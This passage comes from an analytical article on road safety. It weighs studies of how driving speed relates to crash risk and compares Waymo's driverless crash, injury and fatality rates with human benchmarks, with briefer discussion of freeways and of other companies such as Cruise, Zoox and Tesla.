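The Australian studies behind the earlier estimates of an individual driver's risk used a better design. According to GRSP's *Speed and accident risk* (2023), Kloeden and colleagues compared crashed cars with cars that passed the crash site in the same direction, on the same day of the week and at the same hour. Their 1997 study covered 151 cars in crashes on Adelaide streets with a 60 km/h (37 mph) limit. They used laser guns to measure the speeds of four comparison cars for each crashed car, and worked out the crashed cars' speeds from physical evidence such as skid marks and damage.

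The risk of an injury crash was lowest for cars near or below the median speed and rose steeply above it, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Kloeden and colleagues found much the same in a 2001 study of rural roads in South Australia, where cars slower than the average had a lower risk. *Freeway Speeds and Speed Variations Preceding Crashes, Within and Across Lanes* (Kockelman and Ma, 2007) reports that the risk doubled at 10 km/h above the average and was six times as high at 20 km/h above it.

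These studies are the best evidence that a slower car is not a hazard, but they counted only crashes that injured someone. Slow cars could be hit from behind more often without changing the results, as long as no one was hurt. Reconstructed speeds are also uncertain. Davis and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty in a new analysis of Adelaide cars that had run off the road and in an analysis of ten fatal run-off-road crashes in Minnesota. They found no U-shaped curve in either group. However, a car that runs off the road by itself may not have met any other vehicle, so their result is a poor test of Hauer's explanation.

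Other evidence from towns points the other way. Harkey, Robertson and Davis (1990) studied 532 vehicles that had crashed on mostly built-up roads in Colorado and North Carolina. They left out crashes at intersections, on weekends or involving alcohol, and still found a U-shaped curve. *Driver Speed Behavior on U.S. Streets and Highways* reports the same shape for built-up areas. Harkey and his colleagues used police estimates of speed, which are prone to the errors just described, so the Adelaide findings deserve more weight.

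Even if the U-shaped curve is real for human drivers, it might not apply to a robocar, because people who drive unusually slowly may be worse drivers. Shinar notes in *Speed and Crashes*, a review for the US Transportation Research Board, that a slow driver on an open freeway may be an elderly person with failing mental abilities. Slow drivers may also be drunk. In a study that the Federal Highway Administration cites, police found that 48% of the drivers they stopped at night for going more than 10 mph under the limit were drunk, compared with 9% of those going at least 10 mph over it. A robocar programmed to keep to 25 mph has neither problem, although the drivers behind still have to deal with its speed.

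### Does variance kill?

In 1985 the economist Charles Lave compared American states and found that those with more variable speeds had higher fatality rates, while average speed seemed to make no difference. "Variance kills" became a common summary of his claim. He concluded that speed limits should aim to reduce variance, and that this meant acting against slow drivers as well as fast ones.

Lave drew a conclusion about individual drivers from state-level data. Davis showed in 2002 that variance and crash rates can be correlated across groups whether an individual's risk rises with speed, falls with speed or follows a U-shaped curve. For example, everybody on Road A drives at 50 mph. On Road B, half the miles are driven at 40 mph and half at 60, so the average speed is the same but the variance is higher.

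| How risk changes with speed | Risk at 40 mph | Risk at 50 mph | Risk at 60 mph | Crash rate on Road A | Crash rate on Road B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Falls | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| U-shaped | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Road B is 25% worse in every row, even though in the first row its slow drivers are the safest people on either road. This happens whenever the risk curve bends upwards, because the extra risk at one speed is greater than the reduction at the other. We therefore can't tell from a correlation like Lave's whether slow drivers are in danger, or whether making them speed up would save anyone.

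Lave's other finding, that average speed did not matter, has a similar weakness. A companion report, *A Case Control Study of Speed and Crash Risk* (Davis, 2006), simulated pedestrians running into 25 residential streets, using traffic speeds measured on those streets. In the simulation, speed affects whether a driver can avoid a pedestrian. But when Davis compared whole streets, the link between average speed and the chance of a collision was too weak to distinguish from zero. Traffic volume alone predicted the chance of a collision nearly as well as volume and speed together.

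Dispersion may still be harmful. *Speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2014) reviewed the research and concluded that more dispersion goes with a higher risk of accidents, but that the relationship could not yet be described with a formula. One reason may be that average speed and variance tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate (Forbes, 2012, *Human Factors, Safety and the Impacts of Speed*). Researchers also measure dispersion in different ways. Shinar warns that a measurement over a long period can mix rush-hour traffic with free-flowing traffic, so a road may seem to have a wide range of speeds even when the cars on it at any one moment are going at similar speeds.

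The earlier estimate that a robocar doing 25 mph on a 30 mph street would have a 21% to 31% lower risk of a crash is therefore incomplete. There is no reliable number to subtract for the risk of driving slower than the traffic, though the Indiana and Adelaide results suggest that this risk would be small for a difference of 5 mph.

### City streets, rural roads and freeways

The outcome of a rear-end crash depends heavily on the difference between the two cars' speeds. If the cars weigh the same and the driver behind does not brake, each car's speed changes by about half that difference. When a car going 35 mph hits a robocar going 25 mph, the change is about 5 mph. The Federal Highway Administration reports that, in crashes where at least one vehicle needed towing, 4.5 out of every 100 occupants had a moderate or worse injury when the change in speed was 10 mph or less. The figure was 10.6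 for changes of 11–20 mph and 53.4 for 31–40 mph.

On a city street, a robocar that drives 5 or 10 mph slower than other traffic may have many encounters with other vehicles, but a crash caused by the speed difference alone should usually be mild. City drivers must already be ready for much bigger speed differences, because cars often stop and turn. A cyclist or motorcyclist who hits the back of a robocar has less protection than a car's occupants.

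On a two-lane rural road, the speed gap can be larger, and overtaking means driving in the oncoming lane. An impatient driver who misjudges this may hit somebody head-on while the robocar continues undamaged. In Solomon's figures, though, slow driving was linked to a smaller increase in crashes on two-lane highways than on four-lane ones. Vehicles at 38–42 mph were in about 1.5 times as many crashes per mile as vehicles at 48–52 mph on two-lane highways, and 2.4 times as many on four-lane ones. Turning vehicles distort both ratios, so the ratios are weak evidence of how dangerous overtaking is.

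Freeways separate the two directions and have no driveways, so a driver can usually pass a slow car by changing lanes. Kockelman and Ma studied 30-second traffic readings from before 55 injury crashes on freeways in Orange County, California, and found no evidence that speed or variation in speed triggered the crashes. The test was limited because they had to estimate speeds from simple detectors, and a 30-second average can hide one slow car. They also left out the last two and a half minutes before each reported crash time because the reported times were imprecise.

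An earlier study of the same freeways by Golob and colleagues, summarised by Kockelman and Ma, shows that similar speeds are not enough to make a road safe. Speeds varied little both in heavy congestion and in fast traffic close to the road's capacity, but heavy congestion had the highest crash rate, at 6.3 crashes per million miles, and the fast traffic had the lowest, at 0.6.

A robocar that keeps to 65 mph while others do 75 creates the same 10 mph gap as the one in the city example. But Templeton's overnight sleeper car would do 35 mph on a road where others do 70, and even the Indiana study found a high crash rate for vehicles more than 15.5 mph slower than the traffic. With 20 vehicles per mile, other drivers would catch up with the sleeper car 700 times an hour. If a heavy truck hit it without braking, the car's speed would change by nearly 35 mph, which is in the range where about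 half of the occupants had at least a moderate injury.

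## Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

Research on speed suggests that a car keeping to the speed limit should crash less often and do less damage, but only crash records can show how well a computer drives. Waymo has by far the largest record with published mileage, nearly all of it from surface streets (public roads other than freeways). Three groups have compared this record with human driving: Waymo's own researchers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo. All three found that Waymo's cars do better. Their figures differ because they count different events and compare the cars with different human drivers.

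The definition of a crash can by itself change the answer. Until June 2025, the Standing General Order made companies report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot, which few people would report. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early study in San Francisco, compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers and found 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across the groups. Human drivers in the San Francisco area have only 2.4 crashes per million miles in police records, according to *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026).

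### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
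| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The method comes from Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. For Waymo, they count every crash reported under the Standing General Order in which someone was allegedly hurt, inside or outside the robotaxi, regardless of fault. For human drivers, they use police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways.

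Both the robotaxi and human rates count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with somebody else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than they did, yet it would look twice as dangerous if we compared it with one crash per 200 miles. The average crash in American police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the national number of crashes by national mileage gives a human rate that is just over half what it should be.

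NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. But it doesn't correct the human rate of airbag crashes, and its own rate of those crashes is still 82% lower.

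Some parts of a city are also more dangerous than others, so Waymo divides each area into small cells and gives the most weight to human crash rates in the cells where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison probably understates how safe a robotaxi fleet is relative to human drivers if it does much of its driving then.

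Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if that car allegedly contributed. Police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the comparison is fair, but a robotaxi that caused two other cars to collide without being hit itself would not be counted.

The 95% figure for serious injuries is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. A fleet that averaged almost nine over that distance could plausibly have had only three by luck, but nine would still be 85% fewer than 58. The count may also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious and classes a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

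Nearly half of the difference in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 15 of these, while the benchmark predicts 404. They also had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93, and 9 with cyclists, compared with a predicted 65. The improvement was smallest in rear-end crashes. Kusano and colleagues had already found a 96% reduction at intersections over the first 56.7 million miles, and they found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

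### What would a reasonable person report?

To deal with the reporting problem, Teoh and colleagues read the 1,692 records that companies had filed from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates or updates, which left 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. This left 736 crashes.

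The three researchers each judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. If no two agreed, they settled the matter by discussion. They could not use towing alone as a sign of serious damage, because companies collect cars that cannot resume driving themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which a tow truck took only the automated car, and 159 in which it took the other party's vehicle.

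IIHS researchers judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and they counted both groups to be cautious. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so they calculated rates from the 64 of these crashes that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
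|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. The overall result does not depend on how the researchers combined the cities. At the rates in the table, human drivers covering the same number of miles as Waymo in each area would have had about 192 crashes, three times Waymo's 64.

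The Austin figure means very little because it is based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports an injury-crash rate 84% below the human benchmark.

In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 25 crashes, compared with about 38 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 58% lower. The human rate may also be an underestimate, because police in the area record few minor crashes. In their records, 53% of human crashes injured someone, compared with 43% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

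Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, and the result depends heavily on them. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes they considered, they judged 25 reportable, 39 possibly reportable and 308 not reportable. If they had counted only the 25, Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human one. If they had counted all 372, it would be 83% above. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if they had wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45%, which is hard to believe.

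Jang repeated the exercise, using an AI language model to apply written rules. The model classified 26.8% of the crashes in a closely matched sample as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would be 61% below the human rate. However, irrelevant changes to the text altered the model's answer about 18% of the time.

IIHS's researchers also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of those they rejected. These percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes. The researchers counted only 159, so the percentages don't support their conclusion that they had, if anything, counted too many. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, counting the ones with police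 involvement would put its rate about 59% below the human one. Even that may understate the difference, since police might get involved in a robotaxi's minor crash that they would ignore between two private cars.

### Why the human benchmarks disagree

Waymo assumes that police hear of 68% of injury crashes. To compare the human injury-crash rates that Waymo and IIHS used, we can therefore multiply Waymo's human benchmark by 0.68, which gives roughly the rate in police records.

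| Area | Waymo's benchmark without the correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Waymo and IIHS separately estimated almost the same human crash rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 3.6 times IIHS's. The likely reason is that IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate at the time, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the places where its cars drive. Dense city streets generally have more crashes per mile, so IIHS probably underestimated how often people crash on the streets that Waymo uses. But Waymo's approach needs an accurate estimate of human mileage in every small area. If those estimates are too low for busy streets, the human crash rate there will look too high.

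Phoenix and Los Angeles are therefore the best places to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in Phoenix and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Without correcting for unreported human crashes, the reductions would be 58% and 49%. This is a very strict test because it counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash but only the human crashes that police recorded. IIHS found larger reductions of 81% and 77%, but from only nine Waymo crashes across the two areas. A fair estimate is that Waymo has 50% to 80% fewer injury crashes than people driving in the same places.

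Neither team could match Waymo's streets and the human drivers' streets by speed limit. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This somewhat supports Liu's objection that Waymo drives on slower roads than people do. Leaving out freeways removes the biggest mismatch, but a human benchmark that includes fast main roads could still make Waymo's record on serious injuries look better than it should.

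### Newer cars and better drivers

Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, while the human benchmark includes older cars without automatic braking and other safety equipment. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), the insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, tested whether this explains the difference in crash rates. It used third-party claims, in which someone else seeks compensation from the driver's insurer for damage or injury. These claims do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and they give more weight to crashes for which the driver may be to blame. For example, a driver who is hit from behind at a red light will usually face no claim.

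Waymo reports that over 25.3 million miles, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that people driving the newer cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average, so new equipment helps but accounts for little of Waymo's advantage.

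Di Lillo's team included Waymo employees, and insurers' claims data are harder for outsiders to obtain than police records. The claims are still useful because the people who filed them had a financial reason to do so. An earlier study by the same group covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so critics can reasonably ask whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than the human average doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe."

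Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below its benchmark. For careful drivers to match that rate, careless drivers would have to account for at least 82% of the vehicles in injury crashes. That seems unlikely, since careful drivers also get hit by other people. A more cautious estimate is that Waymo has half as many injury crashes as the average driver. In that case, careless drivers would need to account for only half of the vehicles, which is much easier to believe. Waymo's lead over careful drivers is therefore less certain than its lead over the average driver.

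Professional drivers may be a better comparison if robotaxis mostly replace taxis and Uber rides. Waymo says no public data allow this comparison across a wide range of crash types.

### Crashes with nobody in the car

In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Koopman estimated for Zipper that, because of empty seats, robotaxis would do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. If both carry one passenger for half of their miles, the average number of people on board is 1.5 in the taxi, including the driver, and 0.5 in the robotaxi.

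Jang tried to measure the effect in a sample of 167 crashes of driverless cars from all companies. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes in the human sample. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Counting only driverless cars with passengers shrinks the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so empty cars explain about 42% of it. This estimate is rough, because cars with passengers may take different routes and drive at different times than cars on their way to a pickup.

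Jang's 42% figure concerns how often a crash hurts someone, and Waymo's cars also crash less often, so their overall advantage shouldn't be cut by 42%. The IIHS data allow a rough correction. Of the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes that caused an injury or whose severity was unknown. If all 64 cars had been occupied and the same proportion had been in such crashes, there would have been about 29, or 0.58 per million miles. That is twice the rate IIHS reported, but still 61% below the human rate of 1.49.

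Waymo responds to this criticism by saying that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because airbags indicate a hard impact regardless of who was there to be hurt. The large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists also support Waymo's case, since empty seats don't protect people outside the car.

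Liu suggested a bias in the opposite direction, because passengers might be less likely to wear seat belts in a robotaxi, which would make its crashes more deadly. In the IIHS sample, someone was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied cars. The sample is too small to show whether robotaxi passengers differ from other people, but it suggests that most of them buckle up.

### Is the question still unsettled?

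In January 2026, Zipper argued that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The independent researchers he interviewed were not convinced that robotaxis were safer. Liu said he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" and did not have the raw data. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes, which other researchers can download. Liu also wanted experiments that control for things like weather, which crash records can't do. For instance, Waymo's figures come from cities with hardly any snow.

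The IIHS study, six months later, avoids much of the complaint about independence because its researchers used their own human benchmark and decided for themselves which crashes to count. Two of them, however, had written a checklist for studies of this kind with Waymo researchers. They also depended on Waymo for its mileage and its descriptions of crashes, and nearly all the descriptions that companies filed had parts blacked out. But the 68% difference would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported, and federal law requires it to report its crashes.

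Jang's study compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human-driven ones. This can't show that driverless cars crash less often, but it is consistent with the large reduction in crashes at intersections that Kusano and colleagues found.

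Some of Zipper's sources were concerned about the people who help the cars remotely. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wrote that a company can't claim its car is safe without describing the "human babysitting" behind it. Waymo replied that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry standards. The crash record already includes the effect of this help, so it fairly measures the service as Waymo runs it, but it would be a poor guide to a service with far fewer helpers per car.

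Waymo's figures also partly test Koopman's concern about software updates. Over their first 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes that set off an airbag, or 0.48 per million miles. The total is now about 80, so there were roughly 46 in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. If Waymo counted them in the same way throughout, the rate has halved. The mix of cities has changed too, so better software may not explain the whole drop, but there is no sign that updates have made the cars worse overall. A bad update could still do harm before it visibly changed an average over so many miles.

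Zipper was right that Waymo had not driven far enough to settle its death rate, and that its record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. But his conclusion about whether Waymo's cars crash less often per mile on city streets now looks too cautious. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, said that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers." He also warned that the current federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Researchers cannot keep reading every crash report by hand as fleets grow, and there is still no national requirement for companies to publish the miles they drive.

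## Does the good record extend to deaths, freeways and other companies?

Waymo's low injury rate is based on about 180 injury crashes, nearly all on city streets. Its cars have been in only a few fatal crashes, and they began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025. Other companies' records are even harder to judge because they publish little or no mileage.

### Deaths so far

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, in the areas where Waymo operated and excluding freeways. That is one per 45 million miles. The usual American figure is one death per 80 million miles, but this count includes every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes as often as these human drivers, then over 271.3 million miles we would expect

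*271.3 million × 4,895 / 222 billion = 6.0*

Such small numbers depend mostly on chance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but at the human rate only 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo's driverless cars have since been in at least two fatal crashes within the 271.3 million miles. In both, another vehicle hit the Waymo. The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars at a traffic light. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, counted six struck vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A passenger in another car and a dog died. According to Waymo's statement in Highways News' *San Francisco*, the speeding vehicle hit another one, which then ran into the back of the Waymo. The federal crash report,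 copied on a tracking website (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9724*), gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. The crash was the first fatal one in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but it had a human supervisor on board.

The second crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713* describes an empty Waymo slowing with its signal on to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian on the sidewalk. A motorcycle hit the rear left corner of the Waymo, which was moving at 8 mph. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit them and drove off. This is Waymo's account, and a company's report to NHTSA does not establish who was at fault.

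There may have been a third death. Waymo publishes rates for crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, and these imply one such crash in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, and two in San Francisco. The two known deaths presumably occurred in two of these three crashes. The remaining San Francisco crash may also have been fatal, and the count of three could rise if Waymo is still waiting for police reports on other crashes.

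| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Compared with the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −67% | −96% to +21% |
| 3 | −50% | −90% to +47% |

Waymo's cars are therefore probably in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the record can't yet rule out that they are in just as many. Waymo agrees it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

The estimate of six expected fatal crashes is also uncertain. The human count includes motorcycles and heavy trucks, and about 20% of the human drivers' crashes happened where the speed limit was above 45 mph, compared with none of Waymo's. If human drivers would have had only four fatal crashes on the streets Waymo uses, Waymo's two would be less impressive.

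All of these figures count crashes regardless of fault. If human drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in, a fleet like them would be expected to cause about three over this distance and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. The Waymo doesn't appear to have caused either of the known crashes, which is encouraging, but the "half" is a guess and much of the evidence comes from the company.

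This calculation should include later crashes only if it also includes the later miles. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's total covers five other cities and stops in June. In November, an oncoming car struck a Waymo that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix. Three people went to hospital, and The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* cites a local report that the driver who hit the Waymo was the one in critical condition.

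### Can serious injuries stand in for deaths?

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries should not be assumed to apply to deaths. At the human benchmark rates, we would expect about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, of which about six, or roughly one in ten, would be fatal. For Waymo, at least two out of three were fatal. This may be chance, but it could also be because Waymo's count is missing some serious injuries for which police reports had not arrived. Deaths are much harder to miss. The 95% figure may therefore overstate the reduction in serious injuries.

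Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports a very different result from an analysis at Hunter College in New York. It found that Waymo's cars have serious or fatal crashes 1.5 times as often as New York City's for-hire drivers, and more than three times as often in the San Francisco Bay Area. The analysis can't be based on Waymo's count of three, because New York's for-hire drivers would then have one serious or fatal crash per 136 million miles, only a third as often as ordinary drivers in Teoh's data have fatal crashes alone.

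The Hunter College analysis must therefore class many more Waymo crashes as serious. One possible reason is that companies and police grade injuries differently. When a car ran into a Waymo on a Los Angeles freeway in 2024, Waymo reported the worst injury as serious, while the highway patrol called the injuries mild to moderate, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. A fair comparison would grade both groups' injuries the same way and use drivers from the same city. New York's for-hire drivers are an interesting benchmark because they are professionals, but they don't drive in San Francisco.

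### How many miles would settle it?

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. According to that summary, a fleet would need to drive between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles before anyone could show statistically how safe it was compared with human drivers.

The range is wide because the distance needed depends on how much safer the cars are. A fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers, three times the 45 million miles they average per fatal crash. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a fatal crash. A fleet that has had fatal crashes would need to drive farther. The table gives the distance at which the 95% confidence interval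 would first exclude the human rate, if fatal crashes occurred exactly in proportion to miles driven.

| Fleet's rate compared with humans | Fatal crashes expected of humans | Fatal crashes of the fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% lower | 9 | 3 | 0.4 billion |
| 50% lower | 16 | 8 | 0.7 billion |
| 20% lower | 96 | 77 | 4.4 billion |

Autonomous cars drive far more now than they did in 2016. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and 20.9 million there in 2024. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that they drove more than 100 million miles in all cities in the seven months to March 2026. If Waymo merely kept up that pace, it would pass 400 million miles in total in the first half of 2027. At that pace, a large difference in deaths could become clear within a year or so, but a difference of 20% would take decades.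 The cars will have changed by then, so the answer would partly reflect software no longer in use.

Simulation is a quicker way to study fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is not very surprising, because a computer that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will not initiate many of the crashes that people do. The second is more impressive. But replaying human crashes can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause, and Waymo was testing its own product.

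### Freeways

In Teoh's data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo leaves these roads out of its comparisons because it has driven too few miles on them. It says it will report on them separately once it has driven enough. It does not give its freeway mileage or make clear whether its total of 271.3 million miles includes freeway driving.

Waymo's good record on city streets doesn't automatically carry over to freeways, because much of its advantage comes from avoiding kinds of crash that rarely happen there. Freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. The injury crashes that do happen on freeways include rear-end crashes, sideways collisions between vehicles going the same way, and crashes involving a single vehicle. On city streets, Waymo's cars were in 102 crashes of these three kinds, compared with 309 expected of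 human drivers. That is a 67% reduction, compared with 82% for all injury crashes. For rear-end crashes alone, the reduction is 48%.

Even the 67% figure depends on the cars handling freeway speeds as well as city speeds. A car needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 15 from 30 mph, so its sensors have to detect a stopped vehicle or debris from much further away. Stopping when in doubt is a sensible last resort on a quiet street but far more dangerous in a freeway lane. By Waymo's account, the driver who hit its car from behind in Los Angeles in 2024 was doing about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. That crash is not part of the driverless record because the Waymo had a test driver on board, but driverless cars will also encounter drivers who speed like this.

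Freeways are simpler in other ways, with no oncoming traffic or driveways, and Waymo's cars may do very well on them. The little evidence so far shows no obvious problem. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. The cars drove more than 100 million miles in that period, so the rate was below 0.78 per million miles, roughly in line with Waymo's longer record. But the period began three months before the freeway launch and the rate covers all roads, so a poor freeway record could easily go unnoticed.

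Individual crash reports can't fill the gap. One from February 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), describes how a Waymo collided with a car while changing lanes on a freeway. No airbags went off, a tow truck took the Waymo away, and Waymo did not know whether anyone was hurt. Driverless trucks have an even shorter record. Walford reports that Aurora, which hauls freight across the southern United States, had driven nearly 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Human drivers on city streets would have only about one or two injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would prove little.

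### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Baidu

American companies have to report their crashes but not how many miles their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues could therefore count other companies' crashes up to the end of 2024, but couldn't calculate crash rates.

| Company | Crashes with automation in use | Reportable or possibly reportable to police | Of those, recorded as driverless | Published driverless miles |
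|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | 64 | 50 million |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | 41 | None or very limited |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | 0 | None or very limited |
| Others | 54 | 10 | 0 | None or very limited |

Cruise, which General Motors owned, stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Of Cruise's crashes, 35% were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but a company could have a high percentage simply because it had few minor scrapes. Teoh and colleagues also judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of its 41 driverless crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of 64. These shares are too close to show a difference between the companies.

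The missing mileage matters much more, because the same number of crashes could mean a rate above or below the human one. Of Cruise's 41 driverless crashes, 38 happened in 2023. San Francisco, where most of them took place, had a human rate of 2.72 crashes per million miles that year. Cruise would have had to drive about 14 million driverless miles in 2023 to match that rate, and about 22 million to match Waymo's rate for the same year. At 7 million miles, Cruise's rate would have been twice the human one.

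Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 53 crashes in this period. None is recorded as driverless, so they involved test cars with people supervising them. A supervisor can prevent crashes that the software would have had, or cause some by taking over badly. Even complete mileage for those tests would therefore not give the crash rate of a Zoox robotaxi without a supervisor.

Tesla has run its robotaxis both with and without a supervisor on board, so it would need to publish separate mileage for each. The crashes it has reported recently were mild. Walford describes four reports covering mid-May to mid-June 2026. Two involved other vehicles reversing in Austin. In Dallas, a Tesla turned into a parking entrance and hit a metal chain. In Houston, a car had stopped at a dead end, and a remote operator steered it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Because a person was driving, the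 Houston crash counts against Tesla's service rather than its software. Tesla had reported two earlier crashes that followed remote intervention.

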